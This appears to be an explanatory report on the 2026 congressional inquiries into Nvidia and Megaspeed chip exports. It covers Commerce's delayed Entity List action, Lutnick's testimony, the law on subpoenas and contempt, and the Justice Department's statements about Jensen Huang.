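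The damage from the delay depends on what Megaspeed could still buy. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote in a letter of 11 November that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Much of that buying may have happened while Commerce was already investigating. But Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June or October 2025 (accounts differ), so Megaspeed should not have been able to buy directly from Nvidia for at least the last year of the delay.

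An earlier listing would still have helped. Nvidia's block covered only its own sales, while an Entity List entry applies to every seller and to all goods subject to US export regulations. The rule also covers six other companies. Nvidia did not block other firms in Alice Huang's network until November 2026, so Commerce could have cut them off more than a year sooner by listing them after the inspection.

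### Why did the listing take so long?

Bessent blames Commerce. On 13 November he said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had backed the listing for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). He told CNBC that Commerce "has the pen". *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* (Bragg, 2026) reports that Lutnick "slow-walked" the administration's efforts against Megaspeed over the past year.

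Bessent is a good witness because cabinet members rarely accuse each other in public, and he was in a position to know what his own department had asked for. But he also had a reason to keep blame away from the Treasury. The "months" he mentioned might cover most of the delay or only the end of it.

His account also doesn't explain why the other departments did not overrule Lutnick. If State, Defense and the Treasury all had a vote, they had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed over his objections. If the Treasury did not take part, State and Defense had only two of four and needed Energy for a majority. The Trade Representative has no seat. So either the supporters lacked the votes, or they never formally proposed the listing, or Commerce did not circulate their proposal. If they lost a vote, they could have appealed as far as Trump. The committee's records should show which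 of these happened, and would be much better evidence than Bessent's recollection.

Commerce says the Justice Department took over, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry after Justice asked it to. That reasonably explains why BIS agents stopped investigating, since two sets of investigators can get in each other's way. But it doesn't explain the missing listing well, because a different group of officials makes that decision separately.

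Megaspeed already knew about the investigation by June 2025, because agents had been to its premises and questioned its chief executive. Secrecy was therefore a weak reason to delay listing the company after that, even though a listing can prompt a suspect to destroy evidence. Tracing further shipments would have been a better reason, because a listing stops a company's purchases, but the two departments did not offer it in their joint statement.

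They did not mention the Entity List there. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not say which reports were wrong. They credited Lutnick by name for his department's work on the case and pointed to their wider record. Prosecutors under Trump had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, and Commerce had raised its export penalties to eighteen times the level under Biden. This is some evidence against the idea that the administration ignores smuggling, but it does not explain the wait over Megaspeed.

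Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, sides with the critics. Mollman reports that Wilcox told Newsweek it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter, and that Commerce should have blacklisted Megaspeed when the investigation began. The second claim goes too far, because the regulations require specific facts and officials may have little more than a suspicion at the start of an investigation. Wilcox would have a stronger case for blacklisting Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, when BIS had the results of its inspection and may also have had Nvidia's sales records.

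Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked on 6 December why Commerce had acted only once the scandal was public, and said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department. Lutnick could point to evidence that arrived in 2026. But BIS needed only a "significant risk" of diversion to list Megaspeed, so if it had the same evidence a year earlier, publicity most likely explains the timing.

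### Did Nvidia interfere with the investigation?

The New York Times reported on 9 November that Commerce had halted its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026). Teter contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised Nvidia to communicate with them.

It was normal for Nvidia to talk to the investigators, who had asked it for records three months earlier, but the use of Kessler's name was odd. Investigators who hear that their boss has approved a call may think he wants them to be helpful, whether or not he said so.

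A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. This denial is fairly narrow, since it does not rule out a hint or a general invitation to stay in touch. The official added that the investigators told Kessler about the contact, and that he instructed them to continue "strictly by the book". If that is right, the investigators thought the call was worth reporting, and Kessler did not use it as a reason to stop them. An email from Kessler with that instruction would be strong evidence in his favour.

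Since Teter later told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS, the possible harm is bigger than a pause in the inquiry.

Teter could have caused the pause only if Justice asked Commerce to pause after he made contact in August. Even then, investigators would still need evidence that someone acted because of him. The two departments say only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection, so the request could have come before or after his contact.

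### What did Meeks and Kamlager-Dove ask?

Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, put the issue to Lutnick in a letter of 19 November, which Newsweek obtained. Meeks is the ranking member of the Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Mollman, they asked:

- whether Nvidia had received any non-public information about the investigation, including its evidence, its targets or possible penalties
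- whether anyone at Commerce had expressed concerns about Kessler's involvement
- whether Lutnick himself had communicated with Nvidia about Megaspeed
- whether BIS had halted or suspended its investigation, and when and why the case went to the Justice Department.

The question about non-public information is the most important one for Nvidia. The company has said that it routinely communicates with BIS and other agencies to provide information, seek guidance and respond to questions. That may well be true, but it describes Nvidia's general practice and doesn't cover what anyone told Teter in August 2025. The Commerce official's comments about Kessler don't cover that either.

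Teter's testimony has since made Nvidia's access to the department look unusually close. Besides the contact over Megaspeed, BIS had sent him draft conditions for chip sales to China. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, described this as direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Governments often consult companies on technical rules, and Nvidia knows its chips better than any official. But the company would profit from looser conditions, and it had this access while Commerce held records on one of Nvidia's largest customers.

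### What else do lawmakers want from Lutnick?

Lawmakers are also unhappy about chip sales to China that Commerce approved. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details showing that the department had cleared Chinese companies to buy over 850,000 chips made by Nvidia or its rival AMD, according to the Associated Press' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). The Pentagon has identified some of the buyers as having ties to the Chinese military. Stricter checks on Megaspeed would not have stopped these sales, because the department had approved them.

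Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, opened their own investigation into the licences on 12 November. They are the ranking members of the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee, which deal with taxes and tariffs. According to their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), manufacturers in Taiwan send H200 chips to the United States for a security review, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. Commerce then grants a licence to export the chips to China. Wyden and Neal call the tariff an unconstitutional tax on exports. They also say that some approved buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. If so, Commerce failed at a basic check that requires no secret intelligence.

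A classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang links the licences to the scandal. Lotz and Pantazi write that the memo reached Lutnick, which raises the question of how his department weighed the warning while it cleared chip sales. The answer depends on what the memo said and whether Lutnick received it before the approvals, which would be far more damaging than receiving it afterwards.

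On 18 November, Meeks, Kamlager-Dove and Jamie Raskin, the ranking member of the House Judiciary Committee, also began asking whether Lutnick's family finances had shaped his response (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Raskin, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove Probe Whether Lutnick’s Family Finances Shaped*, 2026). Lutnick used to run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, which his sons now lead. *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the Democrats want to know whether the firm's interests affected his decisions on chip exports. A family interest would be a reason to look at those decisions closely, but it would not show that he made any of them for the firm's benefit.

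### Will Lutnick testify in public?

Yes, if he keeps his latest promise. He changed his position several times in three weeks:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 November | A US official says that Lutnick has agreed to testify on 10 December |
| 1 December | Lutnick withdraws, and the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, threatens a subpoena. After Huang's House interview ends, a White House official says that Lutnick will testify after all |
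| 2 December | Commerce announces a transcribed interview under oath on 17 December. Hours later Lutnick promises a public hearing instead |
| 3 December | Commerce confirms the public hearing, and the committee authorises a subpoena in case he does not come |

Scott had asked both Huang and Lutnick to testify in public, according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). When Lutnick pulled out, Scott called his refusal "troubling and potentially telling". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, said he would vote for a subpoena.

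Some reports from 2 December, including Lotz's *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors* (2026), describe the planned session as closed because they predate Lutnick's decision to testify publicly. He was originally going to answer questions in a transcribed interview, and the committee would have published the transcript soon afterwards. Then he wrote on social media, "You guys want a public hearing? I have nothing to hide," according to IANS's *US Commerce Secretary agrees to Dec 17 Senate Banking appearance* (2026). Scott accepted and credited his own subpoena threats for the change. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed the next day that Lutnick would "voluntarily testify at a public hearing".

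The committee may learn less from the public hearing, which Scott called "a win for the American people", than it would from a transcribed interview. Senators usually question a witness in short turns, so Lutnick can use up a senator's time or give a vague answer and wait for the next senator. In a transcribed interview, staff can stay on one subject for an hour and show him documents. Much of the public detail about Nvidia and Megaspeed came from the House's transcribed interviews. A public hearing does, however, let people watch Lutnick answer, and every senator on the committee can take part.

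Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked on 3 December for her committee to join the hearing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026), she argued that her committee has broader oversight of the Commerce Department, and that China gets advanced chips through sales the department authorises as well as through smuggling. Two Republican chairmen had to agree to her request. A joint hearing would bring in more senators who know the licensing issue, but each senator would probably have less time.

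### What does the conditional subpoena do?

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the subpoena during Huang's hearing on 3 December, noting that Lutnick had already rescheduled his testimony once. The committee approved the motion by voice vote, with no audible opposition. If Lutnick fails to appear on 17 December, Scott can issue the subpoena without going back to the committee, though enforcing one against a cabinet member could be slow.

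The committee has not yet subpoenaed Lutnick, and it won't need to if he appears. The vote mainly makes it riskier for him to withdraw again. It also saves time, because Scott would otherwise have to call another vote shortly before the end of the year. Scott and Warren signalled the same day that they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's board as well, but the motion covered only Lutnick.

A voice vote does not record how each senator voted, so it's hard to tell how strongly Republicans supported the motion. Still, any Republican who wanted to protect Lutnick could have objected aloud. Lotz and Pantazi describe the Nvidia scandal as one of the few issues on which Senate Republicans have broadly defied Trump. The president has continued to back his commerce secretary. A White House official told Newsweek on 7 December that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in him. Some lawmakers have suggested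 cutting the Commerce Department's funding or taking away its export powers.

On 1 December, Scott also demanded that Commerce keep all its documents and communications about Nvidia and Megaspeed. Warren, Coons, Wyden and Neal had asked for something similar in November, but Scott's demand carries more weight because he is the Republican chairman and they are in the minority. Scott said on social media that he was "summoning" Kessler, but his letter only asked Kessler to "voluntarily appear" at a public hearing on 10 December.

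Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has questions for Kessler too, and Wilcox has suggested that Congress subpoena him and other senior officials. Kessler may be a more useful witness than Lutnick because he runs the agency that investigated Megaspeed and, by his department's account, the investigators came to him about Teter. He should be able to say when the Justice Department took over and whether anyone ever put Megaspeed's listing to a vote.

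## Can Congress force answers, and what changes in January 2027?

Congress can usually force a private witness to answer, though doing so may take months. Congress has much less power over a cabinet secretary if the president claims the information is privileged. Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027 and decide who receives subpoenas, but Trump's Justice Department will still decide whether to prosecute anyone who defies one.

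Any House subpoena that a witness has ignored will lapse when the current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. A Senate subpoena will probably remain in force, although Justice Department lawyers have doubted this.

### How does Congress compel a witness?

Most witnesses testify because a committee asks them to. *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* (Garvey, 2021) explains that committees can mostly get what they want from the executive branch through voluntary requests or subpoenas they never have to enforce. Garvey is a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does nonpartisan research for Congress.

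The formal route has four steps:

1. A committee issues a subpoena for documents or testimony. The testimony can be a public hearing or a deposition, which is closed questioning that a witness cannot decline as he could an interview.
2. If the witness defies the subpoena, the committee votes to recommend that the chamber hold him in contempt.
3. The full House or Senate votes on the recommendation.
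4. The chamber refers the case to a federal prosecutor, files a lawsuit, or does both.

A subpoena is valid only if the committee has a legislative purpose, meaning that Congress could pass a law on the subject. The subject must also fall within the committee's jurisdiction, and the questions must be pertinent to that subject. The Supreme Court interprets these conditions broadly. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), it held that Congress may examine how existing laws are working as well as whether it needs new ones.

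Export controls pass this test easily. Questions about Jensen Huang's private life are easier to challenge, because the Court has also held that Congress has no "general power to inquire into private affairs". A committee would need to tie those questions to something like his security clearance or Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

Nvidia's witnesses could not refuse to answer just because prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed. During the Teapot Dome oil scandal of the 1920s, a witness refused to answer senators' questions, saying he was saving his evidence for the courts. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for contempt (Garvey, 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*).

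The contempt statute, 2 U.S.C. § 192, makes it a misdemeanour to ignore a congressional subpoena or refuse to answer a pertinent question. The penalty is one to twelve months in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The refusal has to be "willful", which courts take to mean deliberate, so prosecutors don't have to prove bad faith.

Criminal contempt is a poor way to get information. It punishes a witness for refusing, and he generally can't undo the offence by cooperating after the chamber has voted, so he then has little reason to talk.

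A committee that wants the evidence is better off suing. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1365, the Senate can ask the federal district court in Washington to enforce a subpoena, once the full Senate has voted to have its lawyers sue. A judge can then order the witness to comply and, if he refuses, jail him until he does. The House has no such statute, but the same court has allowed House committees to sue when the House authorises it.

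Either chamber could in theory detain a witness itself, without going to court. Congress relied mainly on this power, known as inherent contempt, until the 1930s, but has not used it for decades.

The threat of contempt alone often makes people comply. Garvey cites a study of the years up to 1943 that lists at least 28 witnesses who gave in after Congress threatened them with contempt or charged them with it. In the 1990s, the Clinton White House handed over disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on holding the White House counsel in contempt.

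### What if a witness lies, or says he forgot?

A witness who says "I do not recall" has answered the question, so he is not in contempt for refusing. If the answer is untrue, he may have committed perjury or broken the law against false statements to the government. Each crime carries up to five years in prison, but only perjury requires an oath. Huang and Teter gave their House interviews under oath, so both laws apply to what they said there.

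Falsely claiming to have forgotten something can also be a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that the witness did remember and that the point was material to the inquiry. Huang is therefore safe from prosecution over the 138 times he said he could not remember, unless somebody finds a document showing what he knew when he testified.

Prosecutors have sometimes accepted a plea to a lesser charge than perjury. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, pleaded no contest to contempt in 1977 and avoided a perjury trial. Congress cannot prosecute such cases itself and can only send the evidence to the Justice Department.

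### Why is a company director easier to compel than a cabinet secretary?

Nvidia's directors are private citizens. Their best defence would be the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. They might also argue that a question was not pertinent, or that answering would reveal legal advice. The right against self-incrimination belongs only to people, so Nvidia would struggle to use it to withhold board minutes, even if every director stayed silent.

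The closest recent precedent is the case of Ralph de la Torre, who ran the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care. A Senate committee subpoenaed him on 25 July 2024, and he did not appear. On 19 September the committee approved a criminal referral and a lawsuit, and the full Senate then voted unanimously to hold him in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). He sued the committee on 30 September, claiming the subpoena violated his right against self-incrimination, and resigned as chief executive the next day.

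The Senate can move against a private executive within a few months when both parties are angry with him, but it can't make him answer questions that quickly, because he can also go to court.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have a defence that no director has, because the president can claim executive privilege, a right to keep some communications within the executive branch confidential. If Trump did so, both of the usual ways to enforce a subpoena would be much weaker.

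Criminal contempt would almost certainly fail. The Justice Department declined to seek contempt indictments of Anne Gorsuch Burford under Reagan, Harriet Miers and Joshua Bolten under George W. Bush, and Eric Holder under Obama. It also declined to prosecute Attorney General Merrick Garland after the House referred him in 2024. There is no obvious reason to expect Trump's Justice Department to treat his commerce secretary more harshly.

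The statute that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas has an exception for federal officials acting in an official capacity (OpenJurist, *28 USC 1365*). Since Congress narrowed it in 1996, the exception has applied only when the official's objection rests on a governmental privilege and the executive branch has authorised it. The Senate could therefore have sued Lutnick if he had refused to appear in December only because he feared embarrassment, but it could not use this statute if he stayed away with Trump's approval and a formal claim of privilege.

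The House might do better in court against Lutnick, since the exception applies only to the Senate's statute, but the case would be slow. Miers and Bolten, who had worked in the Bush White House, defied House subpoenas in 2007, and a federal judge did not rule for the House until July 2008.

Executive privilege also has limits. It is easier to justify for advice that Lutnick gave to Trump than for his conversations with Nvidia, because Nvidia is outside the government. Congress can also pressure a department in ways that don't work on a private citizen, such as by cutting its budget, blocking nominees or impeaching officials. Garvey notes that, as of 2021, the House had impeached only one cabinet member.

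### What happens to a subpoena when Congress ends?

The whole House comes up for election every two years, so each House is legally a new body. A House subpoena is no longer binding after that Congress adjourns for the last time, as *Continuing Effect of a Congressional Subpoena Following the Adjournment of Congress* (1982), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded. A contempt recommendation also expires if the House hasn't voted on it by then.

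That happened to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2024. On 24 September it voted 26 to 25 to recommend contempt against Antony Blinken, then secretary of state. The Speaker said he was sure the House would vote on it, but the Congress ended without a vote.

If the full House has already voted and the Speaker has sent the case to the prosecutor, the change of Congress does not legally affect it. House rules also allow a lawsuit to continue into the new Congress, although the House has recently reissued the subpoena in such cases to keep a court from dismissing the dispute as moot.

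The Senate considers itself a continuing body because only about a third of its members face election at a time. The Supreme Court supported this view in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The lawsuit statute also lets a case continue if the Senate or its committee tells the court it still wants the evidence.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Effectiveness of Congressional Subpoenas Issued After an Adjournment Sine Die* (1996), however, concludes that a subpoena has no legal force if issued between the final (*sine die*) adjournment and the start of the next Congress. It says the same of Senate subpoenas, even though the Senate is a continuing body. Courts do not have to follow the opinion, but a reluctant witness could make the same argument.

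### A worked example: a director refuses in December

This case is **hypothetical**. As of 8 December 2026, no committee had subpoenaed any Nvidia director, although Senator Pete Ricketts had called for it.

Suppose a committee subpoenas a director on 15 December to testify a week later about the assurances the government gave the board before Huang's return, and the director does not appear. What happens next depends heavily on which committee issued the subpoena.

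| Stage | Senate Banking Committee | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | It can recommend contempt, but the Senate has little time to vote | It can recommend contempt, but the House must vote before the final adjournment |
| 3 January 2027, if the chamber hasn't voted | The subpoena probably survives | The subpoena and the contempt recommendation lapse |
| January | The new chair can continue with the subpoena or reissue it | The new chair has to issue another subpoena |
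| If the director refuses again | The Senate can sue under its own statute, refer the case to prosecutors, or do both | The House can refer the case, or authorise a lawsuit without a statute that clearly provides for one |

Neither committee would probably finish before the handover. The de la Torre case took eight weeks to get from the subpoena to the committee's contempt vote, and at that speed the Banking Committee would vote on about 9 February. House Foreign Affairs took three weeks with Blinken, and at that speed it would vote on 5 January, two days after its subpoena had lapsed.

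The Senate committee should probably reissue the subpoena in January anyway. That would delay it by a few weeks at most, and the director could no longer argue that the old one had expired. The House committee would have to reissue its subpoena, and might first have to wait until it has members and rules. The House can shorten that wait by authorising the subpoena itself, as it did in January 2025, when it allowed the chairman of the Judiciary Committee to subpoena Garland and two Justice Department employees before the committee had adopted its rules.

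If the House managed to vote before the adjournment, its referral would survive. But it would go to a Justice Department that has said it has no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia, and that serves under a president who had lobbied for Huang's return. A Senate referral would go to the same prosecutors. The Senate's lawsuit does not depend on them, so the Banking Committee is the better place to pursue a director who won't talk.

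The director might still cooperate, because a public contempt vote would embarrass Nvidia and the hearing would probably be less painful than months of litigation. He could also attend and invoke the Fifth Amendment, in which case the committee would learn nothing from him.

### Who takes over in January?

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. In the next Congress, the 120th, they will therefore replace Republicans as chairs of all the committees that have been questioning Nvidia.

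Reporters have described Gregory Meeks and Chris Van Hollen as in line for their posts. The others named below are ranking members, listed on the assumption that Democrats will promote them, as parties usually do.

| Committee | Likely chair | Interest in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Export controls, and whether Huang misled the public and investors |
| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks | Nvidia's compliance and its contacts with the administration |
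| House Intelligence | Jim Himes | Alice Huang and how the chips got past the controls |
| Senate Finance | Ron Wyden | Licences for H200 chips and the tariff on them |
| House Ways and Means | Richard Neal | The same licences and tariff |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Lutnick's family finances |
| Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce | Chris Van Hollen | Commerce's treatment of Megaspeed |

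Wyden, Neal and Raskin will gain considerable practical power. They opened inquiries in November as members of the minority, when Lutnick could ignore their letters at little risk. As chairs, they could ask their committees to enforce the same requests with subpoenas. Republicans will still sit on the committees and can question witnesses, but they will no longer set the schedule.

The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party exists only if each new House votes to continue it. John Moolenaar will lose the chair even if Democrats keep the committee.

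### What have Democrats said they will investigate?

Meeks has the most detailed plans. On 1 December, after the Huang interview, he listed his unanswered questions in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Some are about Nvidia's compliance with export controls and what the company and Huang discussed with the administration, but more are about the administration itself. Meeks wants to know why officials didn't warn Nvidia of their national security concerns, why they didn't vet and reject applications to export H200 chips, and why they adopted no new rules against smuggling.

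In a television interview on 6 December, he repeated that he would continue the investigation as chairman (ABC News, *‘This is only the beginning’*, 2026). He said Huang had agreed to his request to cooperate, perhaps reappear, and make Nvidia's employees and records available. That promise is not legally binding, and nobody has published a timetable. But it makes an early fight over subpoenas less likely, since Nvidia would have to break it.

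Meeks is also interested in the $25 million Nvidia gave towards Trump's new White House ballroom. He says the donation came a month or two before the administration authorised H200 sales to China in December 2025, and that Huang testified that the administration had asked for it. Huang said that his conversations about donations and about export controls were "completely independent and unrelated".

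The timing gives Congress a good reason to ask, but it proves little on its own, because Nvidia had long wanted to sell to China and the administration could have had other reasons to agree. Messages between Huang and officials would be better evidence. Huang promised to preserve his messages with Trump and senior officials from now on, but he has regularly deleted his texts, and Meeks thinks the deleted ones probably included some with the president. The surviving copies may therefore be on government phones, where executive privilege would make them hardest to obtain.

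Warren has said less about her plans for the committee. At the Senate hearing she made a general pledge to fight "in the coming Congress" for limits on AI development, according to Hendrix's transcript. But she also said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him, so she would probably pursue both Nvidia and the officials who regulate it.

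Dayen (2026), in *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?*, complained that the House interview had not focused on Nvidia's business model, and urged Democrats to change that. They could ask, for example, about Nvidia's support for an Ohio data centre campus that will house its hardware and that OpenAI will lease. *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?* (Averre, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in August to provide up to $105 billion in financial guarantees for the campus. A committee could justify this inquiry as preparation for financial or competition laws. But it would take staff away from the chip investigation, and Republicans who want to stop smuggling may not want to investigate how Nvidia finances its customers.

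### Will the scrutiny really increase?

Congressional scrutiny of Nvidia will probably continue, at least in the first half of 2027. Several incoming chairs have already begun inquiries, Huang has agreed to cooperate, and the records Nvidia must preserve will be available for Congress to request. A subpoena issued early in the new Congress could not lapse for almost two years, which removes much of the advantage of stalling.

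Republican anger makes this more likely. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar accused Teter of "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage. He also said Teter had revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, in which Nvidia promised not to bring critical technology production to the United States as a condition of buying the networking company Mellanox. If that is accurate, it gives both parties a new subject to investigate, but so far it is his description of the testimony.

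The House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) complains that Huang had 27 days to prepare but still could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped selling. Mollman and Feldman report that Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety.

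These Republicans won't control subpoenas after January, but their votes could still matter. *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?* (Soisson, 2026) points to thin Senate margins, which mean a contempt resolution could fail if a few Democrats are absent or reluctant. Republican support would also make it harder for Nvidia to dismiss the inquiry as partisan.

This cooperation may not last. Meeks described the Huang interview as the start of "long-overdue oversight of the Trump administration". Republicans willing to question Huang about smuggling may be much less willing to investigate the president's ballroom, and they would have a reason to defend Lutnick if Democrats used him mainly to attack Trump. Cooperation will probably hold up best on Megaspeed, where Republican chairmen have already made the accusations themselves.

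Democrats also have other priorities. After the election, their leaders promised to tackle high costs, corruption and Trump's nominees (Reed and Freeman, 2026, *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms*). Nvidia's donation and Lutnick's finances fit under corruption, but they will compete with other complaints about the administration. Meeks, whose committee would handle both Iran and Nvidia, told ABC that ending the war in Iran was at the top of his agenda and that he would begin "immediately from day one".

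Some members may hesitate to do anything that could force Huang out again, because of Nvidia's importance to the economy. Averre reports that Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent on the news of his return and that the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent. Many voters own Nvidia stock through their retirement accounts. Members have less reason to avoid requesting shipping records, and they would learn more about Megaspeed from those than from another day of questioning Huang.

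## How do the White House and the Justice Department affect the inquiry?

President Trump wants the hearings to end but has no power to end them, and his part in Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia has given lawmakers more to investigate. The Justice Department says it has no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, but it had never formally investigated Huang when Trump announced that the department had exonerated him. Its criminal investigations of Nvidia's customers may produce the best evidence on smuggling, though Congress may have to wait for it.

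### What did the White House do for Huang?

Trump defended Huang before Huang resigned, saying "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong" in remarks that Stanciuc reported on 9 November. Huang told the Senate that Trump called him twice during his eleven days out of the job, according to Mollman and Feldman. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to Nvidia's board to give assurances about his return.

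Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, described Vance's role more strongly after the House interview. *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Vance phoned the board to "assure them and convince them to reinstate Jensen". Convincing the directors means taking a side, which goes further than putting them in touch with officials to help them make up their own minds. Huang had left the board when he resigned, so he probably knows only second-hand what Vance told the directors.

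Trump's account is closer to Khanna's. On the day of the reinstatement, he told CNBC that he had been "speaking to the board directly and indirectly". CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that administration officials spent the preceding weekend working out their strategy.

The White House's case for Huang is mainly economic. "I'd hate to see what would happen to Nvidia without him," Trump said in a clip from ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-6-26* (2026). Some critics share the worry. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who will chair the Senate Intelligence Committee in January, has said that if Huang can't be trusted as chief executive, the economic damage could exceed that of the 2008 financial crisis.

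The administration defends its chip policy on similar grounds. When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, he wrote on Truth Social that this would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers without harming national security. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. David Sacks, his AI adviser at the time, had argued that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would take over foreign markets if American companies stayed out. These arguments support licensed sales, which might even reduce H200 smuggling because buyers who can get a chip legally have less reason to smuggle it. But licences for the H200 do nothing about smuggled Blackwell chips.

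### Why do lawmakers want to investigate these contacts?

A president is free to praise a chief executive or call a company's directors. Lawmakers are more interested in what the officials who vouched for Huang knew at the time, and whether they promised him anything.

Trump may have known about the affair for months. Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed him on it in May, according to a New York Times report cited in The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). If so, lawmakers can ask what Trump did with the information.

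Warner raised the most serious question about promises when he told CBS he wanted to know what assurances Vance or others had given Huang while he was out of office (transcript in Christopher, 2026, *Face The Nation 12-06-2026*). When the interviewer asked if he meant a shield from prosecution, Warner said that was part of it. He gave no evidence that anyone had made such a promise.

Warner also said that Trump, Trump's family and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family were investors in Nvidia, and that he did not believe Huang was unaware of this. Owning Nvidia shares is very common and suggests little by itself. It would look much worse if an official had bought a large stake shortly before approving chip sales, so lawmakers would need the dates and sizes of the trades.

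Trump has become less patient with the inquiry. On 1 December he called Huang's opening statement to the House "very truthful" and said the questioning would take "a few days", according to Xinhua. During the Senate hearing two days later, he wrote that the federal investigation into Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", PBS News reported. The next day he told reporters, "I'd like to see the hearings end so he can get back to work" (The Jerusalem Post's *Blanche says Nvidia, Huang, broke no laws*).

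The committees don't have to do what Trump wants. The Republican-chaired Senate Banking Committee authorised its subpoena for Lutnick on the same day as Trump's post. His opinion could still sway Republicans in a close vote, and he can slow the inquiry more directly, for example by claiming executive privilege over his conversations with Vance.

### Did the Justice Department exonerate Huang?

The Justice Department did not clear Huang, at least not in the way Trump suggested. Trump said on 23 November that the department "did a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang "was exonerated", according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). But two days later Vance said that Justice Department and national security officials had told him Huang was not under investigation (EconoTimes' *Vance Says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Not Investigated by Justice Department* (2026)).

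A Reuters report the same day, carried by The Korea Times, supported Vance's version. Its three sources said the department had not formally investigated Huang. There had been no counterintelligence investigation of him either. Attorney General Todd Blanche instead relied on evidence from two continuing investigations of Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the American server maker Super Micro Computer. The weekend before the reinstatement, he told Trump and Vance that he had no evidence that Huang posed a national security risk. Trump said he and Vance passed this on to the board.

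The evidence from the two customers has some value, because if anyone at Nvidia had knowingly helped them smuggle chips, messages about it could well have turned up in the customers' files. But investigating a customer's shipments is a poor way to find out whether Alice Huang got confidential information from Jensen Huang in private. Nvidia also supplied some of the documents and interviews behind Blanche's conclusion. Blanche was once Trump's personal defence lawyer, so lawmakers who distrust the president won't want to rely on that conclusion.

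Blanche has been more careful than Trump. On 6 December he said there was "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia. He added that this could change "tomorrow or next week", and that he would charge anyone at Nvidia, including Huang, if he learned they had committed a crime. Ma (2026) called this a "qualified endorsement" in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*.

Blanche was less consistent about whether Nvidia is under investigation. He told ABC that there were "investigations going into [Huang's] company", because of "who they are and other companies that they deal with", but told CBS that these were not investigations into Nvidia. He probably meant that investigators are looking at Nvidia's dealings without suspecting the company itself.

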